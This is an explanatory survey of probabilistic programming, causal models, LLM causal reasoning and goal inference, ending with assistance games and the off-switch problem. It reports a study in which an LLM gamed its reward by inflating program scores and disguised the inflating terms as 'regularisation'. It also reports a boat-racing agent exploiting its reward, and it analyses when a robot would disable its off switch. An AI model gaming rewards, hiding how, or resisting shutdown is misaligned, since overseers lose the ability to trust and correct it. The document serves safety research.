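The program model was wrong 3.3 per cent of the time and people 4.5 per cent, though the people answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate. A convolutional network, then the standard design for image recognition, was wrong 13.5 per cent of the time, and a version designed for this kind of comparison 8.0 per cent. The test somewhat favoured the program model, because it had also trained on recordings of pen movements, while the networks had trained only on images.

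People and the machine also did four other tasks, and judges tried to tell their work apart. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The judges were right 52 per cent of the time for drawing new examples of a character, 59 per cent for splitting a character into strokes, 49 per cent for inventing characters to suit an alphabet, and 51 per cent for inventing characters freely.

*The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019), a progress report, found that many networks had achieved low error rates, but often on easier versions of the task. Researchers had begun comparing characters from different alphabets and adding rotated copies of characters to the training data as new characters. Prototypical networks, a leading method, had an error rate of 4.0 per cent under those conditions. When Lake and colleagues retrained one for the original task, its error rate was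 13.7 per cent. But another network, trained with rotated and distorted copies, achieved 1.5 per cent on characters from the same alphabet. No new system had attempted all five tasks.

A neural network finally beat the program model under the original test conditions in *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (Polis and Ilin, 2021). The network used attention, the mechanism behind language models, to match parts of one image with parts of another, and its error rate was 2.5 per cent. The error rate fell to zero when the network could also use the fact that the 20 test images all showed different characters, which allowed matching by elimination.

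| Method | Errors after training on 30 alphabets | Errors after training on 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% | none |
| Bayesian Program Learning | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Convolutional network (2015) | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% |
| Polis and Ilin's network | 2.5% | 21% |

These figures exclude rotated copies, and there is no second figure for people because nobody trained them. With rotated copies, Polis and Ilin's error rate after five alphabets fell to 4.9 per cent. These results fit Sutton's account fairly well. Built-in knowledge of how pens work helped most when data were scarce, and the advantage disappeared as networks improved and researchers found ways to give them more data.

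The other tasks are harder to judge. Polis and Ilin's network can classify whether two images match, but it can't draw. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) describes a model that needs no background training and draws characters that judges largely couldn't tell from human ones. But *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) points out that such tests don't measure whether a machine's drawings are as varied as people's, so a system that nearly copies its example could do well.

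General-purpose models have also had trouble with these characters. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, 2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro whether one Omniglot character was a rotated version of another. The models were right 76 and 77 per cent of the time, respectively, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, though GPT-5.2 was almost perfect on photographs. The rotation task differs from the original five, and both companies now have much stronger models.

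### Assumptions that people can read

Probabilistic programs are attractive for safety because a reviewer can read their assumptions and dispute them before anyone relies on the answer. The answer is a probability distribution, which the reviewer can trace back to particular variables.

In *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling*, Feinman and Lake (2020) reviewed the Omniglot model in this way. They objected to its assumption that a character's strokes are largely independent. Real strokes depend on one another, and characters sampled directly from the model's prior were too simple. Feinman and Lake replaced this part of the model with neural networks that learn which strokes go together. The new model had an error rate of 5.7 per cent on classification and handled four of the five tasks, but nobody can read the assumptions inside its neural parts.

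Feinman and Lake also found a case where the original model's explicit uncertainty was misleading. People drew one character in several ways, but the model split all nine images of it into strokes in the same way.

The bigger limitation was the labour of figuring out how handwriting works and putting it into code that was useless for anything else.

### Language models as authors

LLMs displaced probabilistic programs as a route to general reasoning. A user can tell a chatbot about a canoe race in which one paddler has a bad shoulder and ask who will win, even though nobody has written a model of canoe racing. Statisticians kept using Stan and similar languages for problems small enough to model by hand, and by about 2022 the field could fairly be described as confined to those problems.

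The same LLMs made the programs much easier to write. *From Word Models to World Models* (2023) proposed treating a line of thought as a program with three parts: a model of the situation, the evidence, and a question. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) presented a system that writes such a program for each new problem. Given a description of a canoe race, an LLM first translates the stated results and questions into code, using placeholders for anything it hasn't defined. It then describes the background in words, for example that stronger athletes tend to row faster, and lists which variables depend on which. Finally, it turns this background description into a program, and an ordinary inference engine computes the answer. At each stage, the LLM produces several candidates, and a second prompt is used to choose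 the best.

Wong and colleagues compared the system's answers with people's judgments about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. In the hardest version, other participants had added facts that they thought would change the prediction. The system matched people's judgments better than the same LLM did alone, with or without written reasoning. This is good evidence that an LLM can find the relevant variables, but the standard was human judgment, which can be wrong. The system chooses the program with a heuristic, then uses Bayes' rule for the inference step.

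Researchers have since tried the idea on scientific problems. In *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), an LLM proposes theories as programs that predict the result of every experiment under consideration. This makes it possible to choose experiments for which the theories predict different results.

### Steering a language model's output

Probabilistic programming can also control what an LLM writes. Suppose that *p(x)* is the probability an LLM gives to a complete text *x*, and that Φ(*x*) scores how well the text satisfies some stated constraints. In the simplest case, Φ is 1 if the text satisfies them and 0 if not. The texts one wants come from the distribution

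$$g(x)=\frac{p(x)\,\Phi(x)}{Z}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. This is Bayes' rule with the LLM as the prior. An obvious method is to generate whole texts and discard the bad ones, but this takes 1/*Z* attempts on average, which may be millions. Many systems instead block forbidden words at each step. That is fast, but it produces the wrong distribution.

Suppose an LLM is writing a database query. It first chooses the table `orders` with probability 0.9 or `sales` with probability 0.1. The `orders` table lacks the column the question is about, so the LLM gives the valid column names there a total probability of only 0.01, compared with 0.9 for `sales`. The probability of a valid query is therefore 0.009 using `orders` and 0.09 using `sales`, so 91 per cent of valid queries should use `sales`. Blocking invalid names still results in 90 per cent of queries using `orders`,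 with a column that makes little sense.

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects this by writing many texts in parallel and moving effort to the promising ones. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (2023) introduced the approach, with a library in which users write their constraints as a probabilistic program. With 100 texts, the example goes as follows:

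1. Each text gets its first word from the LLM. About 90 begin with `orders` and 10 with `sales`.
2. Each text gets a valid column name, and its weight is multiplied by the total probability the LLM had given to valid names. The 90 texts have a combined weight of 90 × 0.01 = 0.9, and the 10 have 10 × 0.9 = 9.
3. Slower checks, such as running the unfinished code on a test case, adjust the weights further.
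4. The program draws 100 new texts from the old ones in proportion to their weights. About 91 now begin with `sales`, and the process continues from there.

As the number of texts grows, the results approach the correct distribution. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on generating data-science code and database queries, inferring goals, and designing molecules. Small open models steered this way beat models more than eight times their size. The method also beat approaches that check only finished texts, while using a fifth to a tenth as many samples.

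Loula and colleagues also checked whether the theory contributed to the gains by estimating how far each method's output was from *g*. The methods that came closest were also the most accurate. So a better approximation to the posterior helped here, whereas for the image classifiers in the last section, the standard posterior did worse than a sharpened one.

The guarantee covers only what Φ measures. A syntax checker, for example, can't verify whether a query answers the user's question. Loula and colleagues allow a second LLM to be the critic, but then the method steers towards whatever that LLM scores highly. The method is good for constraints that a computer can check, but not for ones like "do not help anyone commit fraud".

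### Are the programs right?

A program written by an LLM may be readable and still describe the problem badly. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, asked nine LLMs to write 45 programs each from neutral descriptions of data. Depending on the LLM, 74 to 100 per cent of the programs ran. Of those that ran, 15 per cent (for Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 47 per cent (for GPT-4o-mini) were statistically wrong, and ordinary software tests caught none of them.

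A typical mistake is to use a Poisson distribution, the textbook choice for counts, on data that vary too much for it. If a hospital averages ten admissions a day, a Poisson model puts the chance of more than 20 on a given day at about 1 in 630. During a flu season there might be several such days in a month. The program would still run and assign high confidence to its forecast.

Statisticians catch such errors by comparing data simulated from the fitted program with the real data, and by testing predictions on data they held back. Xu and colleagues tried these checks on 200 programs with planted errors. The checks caught 88 per cent when a correct program was available for comparison, and 62 to 78 per cent when one was not. The results also helped seven of the more capable LLMs repair their own faulty programs. The models fixed 84 per cent when they saw the results, compared with 71 per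 cent after a review by another LLM and 46 per cent with no feedback. When they learned only that all the software tests had passed, they fixed 36 per cent, apparently because this led them to leave faulty programs unchanged.

A different problem arises when developers train an LLM on the score its programs report. In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) did this with a small Qwen model, with funding from the UK's ARIA programme on formal world models. The model wrote programs to explain three yes-or-no results, and its reward was the program's score, which is meant to be the logarithm of the probability the program gave to those results. A correct program divides a total probability of 1 among the eight possible sets of results, so its score can't be above zero. But the language, PyMC, has a statement that adds any number to the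 score. Modellers have legitimate uses for this statement, and the prompt listed it as allowed.

By the fifth training step, the probabilities in some programs no longer summed to 1. A few programs reached the maximum reward of 20, which corresponds to a "probability" of about 485 million. The LLM had given some of the added terms harmless-sounding names such as "regularisation". The statement appeared in only about 4 per cent of working programs over the two runs, but the runs lasted fewer than 30 steps.

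Karwowski and colleagues responded with a restricted language in which this kind of cheating is impossible. A program must observe each data point exactly once, may not add arbitrary numbers to its score, and may not add two probability distributions together without averaging them. They prove that if *Z(y)* is the probability a program reports for data *y*, every program in the language satisfies

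$$\int Z(y)\,dy=1$$

The proof works because each data point contributes one factor, which is a probability distribution given the earlier points and so integrates to 1. A checker for Stan was built on the same principles, and 62 per cent of 1,163 published Stan models met its rules with minor changes or none.

The theorem stops a program from inflating its score, but it does not catch the error in the Poisson model of hospital admissions, which satisfies every rule. Statistical checks are needed to catch that error, and they also miss some errors. Xu and colleagues note that two programs can make identical predictions while encoding different causal relationships. A program in which umbrellas cause rain may fit the weather records exactly as well as one in which rain causes umbrella use, but it will wrongly predict the effect of an umbrella ban.

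## Causal models and learning under changed conditions

A causal model describes which variables cause which others, as well as which tend to occur together, so it can predict that banning umbrellas would not reduce rainfall. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the most widely used mathematics for such models, starting in the 1980s. Safety researchers became interested because conditions after deployment often differ from those in the training data, and a system that has learned causes should cope better when they do.

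### Observation and intervention

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Pearl writes do(*X* = *x*) for an intervention that forces *X* to take the value *x*. The intervention removes the arrows leading into *X* and leaves every other mechanism unchanged.

Take a hospital where half the patients with some disease are severely ill. Doctors give a drug to 80 per cent of the severe cases and 20 per cent of the mild ones. Severe cases recover 30 per cent of the time without the drug and 40 per cent with it, and mild cases 80 and 90 per cent. The drug therefore adds ten points in both groups. But in the hospital's records, only 50 per cent of patients who took it recovered, against 70 per cent of those who didn't, because most of the people who took it were severely ill. With *r* for recovery, *d* for the drug and *s* for severity, the two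 calculations are

$$P(r\mid d)=\sum_s P(s\mid d)\,P(r\mid d,s)\qquad\quad P(r\mid \mathrm{do}(d))=\sum_s P(s)\,P(r\mid d,s)$$

The first formula uses the share of severe cases among people who took the drug, while the second uses their share among all patients. By the second formula, 65 per cent would recover if everyone took the drug and 55 per cent if nobody did. A system that had learned only the correlation would advise against the drug, even though it improves recovery.

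The second formula is valid here only if nothing besides severity affects both the doctors' choice of treatment and recovery. If the hospital had never recorded severity, more records of the same kind would not show the treatment's effect on recovery, but a randomised trial would.

A counterfactual is about what would have happened in a past case if something had been different. Suppose 90 per cent of mildly ill patients recover with a drug and 80 per cent recover without it. If the drug never harms anyone, the probability that a patient who took it and recovered would have recovered anyway is 0.8/0.9, or 89 per cent. If it cures some patients and harms others, that probability could be as low as 78 per cent with the same recovery rates, and even a perfect trial can't distinguish the two cases. Pearl describes association, intervention and counterfactuals as three rungs of a ladder, because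 data from one rung generally aren't enough to answer questions on the next.

### Invariant risk minimisation

The causal approach to changed conditions assumes that the mechanism producing an outcome stays fixed while the circumstances around it vary. If so, a predictor that uses only the outcome's direct causes should keep working. For example, suppose one hospital gives a drug mainly to severe cases, so the drug is correlated with poor recovery. If a second hospital assigns the drug by lottery, that correlation will disappear, but the drug's effect on a mild case will be the same as before.

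*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with three variables, where *X*₁ causes *Y* and *Y* causes *X*₂. An ordinary regression of *Y* on both *X*₁ and *X*₂ gives *X*₂ a weight of 0.91 in one environment and 0.95 in a noisier one. A regression on *X*₁ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both environments. If an intervention sets *X*₂ to a million, the first regression's prediction will be wrong by over 900,000, and the second's will be unaffected.

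Nobody can draw a useful causal graph over the pixels of a photograph, however. A network trained on cows in pastures and camels in deserts may learn to recognise grass and sand, and the designer has no variable called "grass" to remove. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed collecting data from several environments and looking for features on which the same final classifier is best in every one:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

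Here Φ turns an input into features, *w* is the classifier, and *Rᵉ* is the average loss in environment *e*. This problem is hard to solve directly, so the practical version adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss. The penalty is large when scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the loss in some environment.

Invariant Risk Minimization tested its method on handwritten digits. The task was to say whether a digit was below five, but a quarter of the labels were flipped at random, so the digit's shape gave the right answer 75 per cent of the time. Each image was then coloured red or green, with the colour matching the label 80 per cent of the time in one training environment, 90 per cent in the other and 10 per cent in the test. A predictor that uses colour should be more confident in the second training environment than in the first, so the method penalises it, while a predictor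 that uses shape should be equally confident in both.

Ordinary training reached 87.4 per cent accuracy in the training environments and 17.1 per cent in the test environment. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) reached 70.8 and 66.9 per cent. A network given only grey images, and so unable to use colour, reached 73.0 per cent in the test environment.

Arjovsky and colleagues also proved that, in linear models, features that are invariant across the training environments are invariant everywhere if those environments are numerous and different enough. The number of environments required grows with the number of parameters. The researchers had no such theorem for neural networks but hoped two environments would often be enough.

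### Ordinary training catches up

The next year, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four researchers who developed IRM, published a much less favorable comparison, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven image datasets. Each dataset has several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and they held out one domain at a time for testing. They gave ordinary training the same care as the other methods, including a large network, randomly altered copies of the images and a systematic search for good settings.

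| Data used to choose the settings | Coloured digits: ordinary | Coloured digits: IRM | All seven datasets: ordinary | All seven datasets: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| One training domain left out at a time | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Examples from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

The coloured-digit figures are averages over all three environments, each used in turn as the test. IRM had a large advantage only when the researchers chose its settings, such as the penalty weight, using data from the test domain. Someone preparing for unknown conditions doesn't have such data. Choosing the settings with held-out examples from the training domains instead favours networks that use colour, which IRM is meant to prevent.

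No other method beat ordinary training's average by more than one point. The comparison is a little unfair to IRM, which was designed to handle misleading correlations. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in the six datasets other than the coloured digits, a change of domain alters how images look but probably not how they map to labels. But IRM also failed on the coloured digits, where the misleading correlation is severe.

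*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) models data in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and others have a relation that varies between environments. It shows that even with careful tuning and unlimited data from each environment, linear IRM finds the right predictor only if there are more environments than varying features. If chest X-rays had 500 varying features, such as the scanner's settings and the marks in the corner, a developer would need data from at least 501 hospitals.

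For non-linear models, they proved that a predictor can almost satisfy the IRM objective and nearly match the right predictor on the training environments, yet behave like an ordinarily trained model in environments that are different enough. Where the correlations reverse, its accuracy is close to zero. Training might find a better predictor, but the objective gives no reason to expect it. The same results apply to several methods that others had proposed as improvements on IRM.

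Large-scale pretraining then solved much of the practical problem in another way. OpenAI's CLIP (2021) learned from 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP and a standard network trained on ImageNet both scored 76 per cent on ImageNet photographs, but on sketches of the same kinds of object CLIP scored 60 per cent and the standard network 25 per cent. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022) attributed the gain mainly to the diversity of the training images. A dataset of that size contains sketches, cartoons and cows on beaches, so a model trained on it receives far fewer unfamiliar inputs.

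Training on broad data is a heuristic, since no theorem specifies which changes in conditions it covers. A correlation that holds across the web can still mislead a model. Training on broad data nevertheless replaced invariant learning, whose guarantee no longer held for the networks people used and which showed no reliable advantage in tests.

Explicit causal structure still helps in some narrower settings. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares predictive models with and without the correct causal graph. With matched data and a full view of the environment, the graph made no difference to errors under changed conditions, but it limited errors when part of the environment was hidden or its layout changed. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) treats a change of conditions as an intervention on a causal model, and proves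 that a standard family of planning algorithms still applies when the planner isn't told which change has happened. This guarantee depends on an accurate causal model, which isn't available for most real environments.

### Do language models reason about causes?

An LLM's training text contains many statements about what causes what, so the model can answer many causal questions from memory. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argued that LLMs answer causal questions only in this way. On their account, a causal fact such as "altitude affects temperature" is just another pattern in the text, and a model can learn that people assert it without being able to work out new causal facts.

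To test reasoning separately from memory, researchers began generating questions automatically. CLadder, released in 2023, produces yes-or-no questions from random causal graphs and probabilities, covering all three of Pearl's rungs. Recent reasoning models regularly score over 90 per cent. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, argue that these scores mean very little. They trained a random forest, a simple classifier that does no causal reasoning, on superficial features of the questions, and it scored 87 per cent. When they deleted the causal graph and background conditions, without which the questions have no determinate answer, the accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. With some or all of the probabilities deleted, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, changing "hard-working" to "working"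 took GPT-5.2 from always right to almost always wrong.

Clarke and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the models saw CLadder questions in training and learned the generator's habits. This is plausible, but the deletions are better evidence against the test than against the models. On many questions about treatment effects, a sensible person with no graph would compare two stated probabilities and usually be right. A better test would include more cases like the hospital drug, where that comparison gives the wrong answer. In the researchers' other main result, frontier models did no better than guessing on CounterBench, an independent set of counterfactual questions, while the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79 per cent. This is puzzling, because if the models had learned CLadder's patterns, one might expect those patterns to have helped them too.

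*METER* (2026) tests all three rungs using the same passages. It found that irrelevant details distracted the models when they had to identify causes, and that their answers on the higher rungs often departed from the passage.

Stronger evidence comes from making models run experiments. Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*ACED*, 2026) built simulated systems governed by hidden causal models. In one set of tasks, the question specifies which causal effect or decision matters, and an agent can request observations or interventions before answering. Claude Opus 5.5 got 94 per cent of the main tasks right when it could experiment, compared with 49 per cent when it guessed without data, although the guessing score comes from a somewhat larger set of tasks. On simpler questions, nine of 17 models reached at least 96 per cent with at least one agent design. Reciting facts from text can't explain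 these high scores, because the answers depend on data from the simulation.

The other set is closer to real troubleshooting. A greenhouse or data centre has lost output, and the agent has 15 experiments to find the cause among about 25 controls. The controls have realistic names, but the researchers assigned their causal roles at random, so agents cannot rely on background knowledge. To pass, an agent must recover at least 90 per cent of the best available improvement and explain the mechanism. GPT-6 Astra passed 43 per cent of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol 32 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 17 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro and every open-weight model scored below 4 per cent.

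The GPT-6 models usually tested the right controls in the right direction but often got the dose wrong or missed a second control. No model repaired more than 6 per cent of the systems with two independent causes. A simple script that ranked controls by their correlation with output and then tested them found a working fix 51 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the best model. Memory was part of the problem, since GPT-6 Astra's pass rate rose from 41 to 56 per cent when it could see its full history instead of only its notes. So the strongest version of the parrot argument looks wrong, but these models were still unreliable at deciding what to test.

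### Does robustness require a causal model?

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked whether a system could cope with changed conditions without causal knowledge. In their setting, an intervention changes an agent's surroundings, and the agent then makes a decision to maximise some utility. It knows what changed but can't practise under the new conditions. Its regret, δ, is the utility it loses compared with the best possible decision.

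"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent has zero regret under every intervention of a certain simple kind, and under every random mixture of them, then its decisions are enough to identify the causal graph and probabilities of all the variables that affect its utility. This holds for almost all decision problems, and the exceptions require finely tuned probabilities. If the agent's regret is instead at most a small amount δ, one can recover an approximate model. Its error grows in proportion to δ, and it may miss weak causal links.

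The proof uses the mixtures to turn decisions into measurements. Say an agent must bet on whether a machine will fail, and it fails with probability *p*. With probability *q*, a mechanic fixes it first. The chance of failure is then (1−*q*)*p*, and the best bet changes when this falls to one half, at a point *q*\*:

$$(1-q^*)\,p=\tfrac12\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad p=\frac{1}{2(1-q^*)}$$

An observer who sees the bets switch at *q*\* = 0.375 can infer that *p* = 0.8. The observer then raises the room temperature and repeats the exercise. If the switching point moves, temperature affects failure.

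The theorem applies only under restrictive assumptions. The agent must handle interventions on every variable in its environment, which nobody has shown for any large model. Its decision must also not influence the variables that determine its utility, so the theorem covers classifiers and forecasters but not robots or software agents. Richens and Everitt expected that this second restriction could be removed, and the later paper *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation* addresses it. The theorem also does not cover biased sampling or entirely new variables. It does imply that a system without a good causal model will fail under some intervention, though perhaps one that never occurs in practice.

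Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, kept the environment fixed and varied the goals. "World model" has many meanings, from video generators to learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. Here it means the probability *P* of each next state, given the current state and an action. If an agent can achieve goals made of up to *n* successive subgoals, with a success rate at least 1−δ times the best possible, its behaviour determines an estimate $\hat P$ with

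$$|\hat P-P|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

An observer obtains the estimate by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, such as getting a certain result at most *k* times in a series of attempts or getting it more than *k* times. The value of *k* at which the agent's choice switches shows how likely the result is.

With *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error for an event with a probability of 0.5 is at most about 0.07. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the bound is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent could therefore meet the conditions without having learned that a one-in-a-hundred accident can happen. The theorem also assumes that the agent can observe the whole environment and that every state can be reached from every other, which rules out irreversible accidents. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial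 Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of the environment. Richens and colleagues proved that agents that optimize only for the next step need no world model.

Such a model is also not fully causal, because it can leave open which of two variables that change together is the cause. Adapting to new environments therefore takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Richens and colleagues hope that engineers can extract world models from capable agents and use them to check the agents' plans. The theorem guarantees that the information is in the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent uses it to plan or that extracting it is practical. Their experiments used an environment with 20 states and five actions.

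### Experiments inside a network

Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work internally, directly adopted Pearl's idea of intervention. The idea suits networks unusually well because a network's computation is itself a causal graph. Anyone with access to the parameters can also set an internal value and run the network again, which a hospital can't do with the severity of an illness.

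The basic technique is activation patching, where activations are the numbers a network computes on its way to an answer. To find out where an LLM handles the location of a landmark, a researcher might proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and save all its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in the city of", which should produce "Rome".
3. Repeat the second run, but replace the activations at one layer and one word with those saved from the first run.
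4. Measure how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeat for other layers and words.

Step 3 is a do-operation. It provides better evidence than reading the city from the activations, because a network may contain information it doesn't use.

Causal abstraction extends this to test a whole hypothesis about how a network computes something. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it starts by adding the first two and stores their sum in a particular group of neurons. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2, 3 but replaces the activations of those neurons with those from a run on 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, the network should output (4 + 5) + 3 = 12. The hypothesis is scored by the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

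A 2022 experiment used a small language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in the model's activations, and when they edited this representation, the predicted moves changed to match the new board. As Richens and Everitt note, this worked even for boards outside the training distribution, much as one would expect if the network had a causal model of the game.

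These methods have several known weaknesses. A patch can create a combination of activations that never arises in normal use, so the network's response may reveal little about its ordinary behaviour. Other parts of a network sometimes compensate for a change, which makes an important component look irrelevant. A high causal-abstraction score can be meaningless if the researcher may use any mapping, however complicated, between activations and the variables of the hypothesis. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly mild conditions, some such mapping fits any network to any algorithm. In its experiments, models with random parameters got a perfect causal-abstraction score on a language task they couldn't do. Researchers therefore have to limit the mappings they consider, often to linear ones, although no theorem shows that networks store their concepts linearly.

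Richens and colleagues also object to the common argument that a network has a world model because it responds sensibly when interpretability researchers alter its internal representation of the world. Sensible behaviour under interventions is close to what Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes, so the argument risks presupposing the causal model it is meant to reveal. Patching experiments, like other tests, also cover only the prompts the researcher tried.

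## Inferring human goals, from inverse reinforcement learning to human feedback

A system with a good causal model can predict what its actions will do, but it still needs a goal, and people are bad at writing goals down. In 2016, OpenAI researchers rewarded an agent for its score in a boat-racing game. It learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Some researchers hoped to avoid such mistakes by having machines work out the goal from what people do.

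### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning goes from a reward function, which gives a number to each situation, to the behaviour that collects the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning runs the other way. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the observed behaviour is optimal and ask which reward functions would make it so. Let π be a policy, meaning a rule that picks an action in every state. Let $Q_R(s,a)$ be the total reward, with later rewards discounted, from taking action *a* in state *s* and following π afterwards. Then π is optimal for the reward function *R* if

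$$Q_R(s,\pi(s))\ \ge\ Q_R(s,a)\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

Many reward functions satisfy this. One that is zero everywhere always does, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Ordinary cases are more troublesome. Suppose Maria walks to work through the park, although the road is shorter. She may like trees, dislike traffic, want the exercise or have letters to post at the far gate. All four goals explain every walk she has taken, but a robot planning her route when the park is closed needs to know which is right.

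Ng and Russell broke such ties with rules of thumb, such as preferring rewards under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. Later researchers replaced perfect optimality with noisy choice:

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\kappa Q_R(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\kappa Q_R(s,a')}}$$

Here κ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With κ = 1, Maria takes the park 88 per cent of the time if it is worth 2 more to her than the road, and 27 per cent of the time if it is worth 1 less. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the first a probability of 0.77 after one walk through the park and 0.97 after three. But her choices depend only on κ multiplied by the difference in value, so a difference of 4 with κ = 0.5 would fit them just as well as a difference of 2 with κ = 1.

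In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that behaviour that fits a rational person with some set of goals also fits a person who has the opposite goals and always picks the worst way to reach them. They argued that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the second reading. Anyone who infers goals from behaviour therefore has to assume something about how people make mistakes, and can't learn it from the behaviour alone.

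### Assistance games and the off switch

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) has the robot act alongside the human instead of only observing her. In this assistance game, both act in the same world and receive the same reward, *R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)*, but only the human knows θ, the parameters that determine what is rewarded. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it as the human acts. Because the human gains when the robot understands her, she has a reason to choose actions that teach it about θ.

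Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used this set-up to argue that such a robot would let people turn it off. Suppose a robot has an action that, by its own estimate, is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait. A rational person who knows what the action is worth to her will allow it only if it is good, so

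$$\text{act at once: } 0.6\times 10-0.4\times 10=2\qquad\quad \text{wait: } 0.6\times 10+0.4\times 0=6$$

Disabling the off switch would reduce this robot's payoff by 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The human's veto gives the robot information about θ, and free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off. A robot that treats its reward function as fixed learns nothing from a veto.

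The obvious trouble is that people aren't rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch. In the numerical example, suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, and let *p* be the robot's probability that the action is good. Waiting is then worth 10*p* − 10*e* and acting at once is worth 20*p* − 10. The robot does better to wait than to act only if

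$$e<1-p$$

At *p* = 0.6, it would tolerate a person who is wrong up to 40 per cent of the time. At *p* = 0.95, it would tolerate only 5 per cent, and a robot that is certain defers only to someone who never errs. The paper has a more general version for a robot whose belief about the action's value *U* is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the next best option is

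$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi_H'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(C)$$

where $\pi_H'(U)$ is how steeply the person's probability of approving rises with *U*, and *C* is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done alone. If she presses the switch at random, only the loss in the second term remains.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the bell curve and the particular model of human error, on the grounds that neither is usually realistic. It solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of irrationality, and shows that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. The theory is more general as a result, but someone still has to give the robot the right statistics.

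Making the robot very unsure is also a poor way to make it safe. In the original paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty made it defer more and achieve less, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

A wrong prior is harder to deal with than an irrational human. If the true probability is still 0.6 but the robot starts from 0.99, and the person errs 5 per cent of the time, the robot will act without asking. Acting is really worth only 2, while waiting would have been worth 5.5. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) objects that a shutdown button is a last resort for when something has gone wrong, so it should work even if there are critical errors in the prior, the reward function or the robot's classification of its own actions. The paper proposes a small verified module that obeys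 shutdown commands whatever the rest of the system computes, combined with goals that give the system no reason to remove the module. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent will shut down when it should under four conditions, but these are demanding in an emergency. They include that the human never requests shutdown unnecessarily and that the agent knows everything the human observes.

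The third objection comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, which argued about this with Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. As a robot learns about θ, it becomes more certain and gains less by waiting for the human's decision. With a rational human, its advantage from waiting is 10(1 − *p*), which falls from 4 at *p* = 0.6 to 0.1 at *p* = 0.99. The robot could also study people by other means and then disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, since the human's decision is the only source of information in their game.

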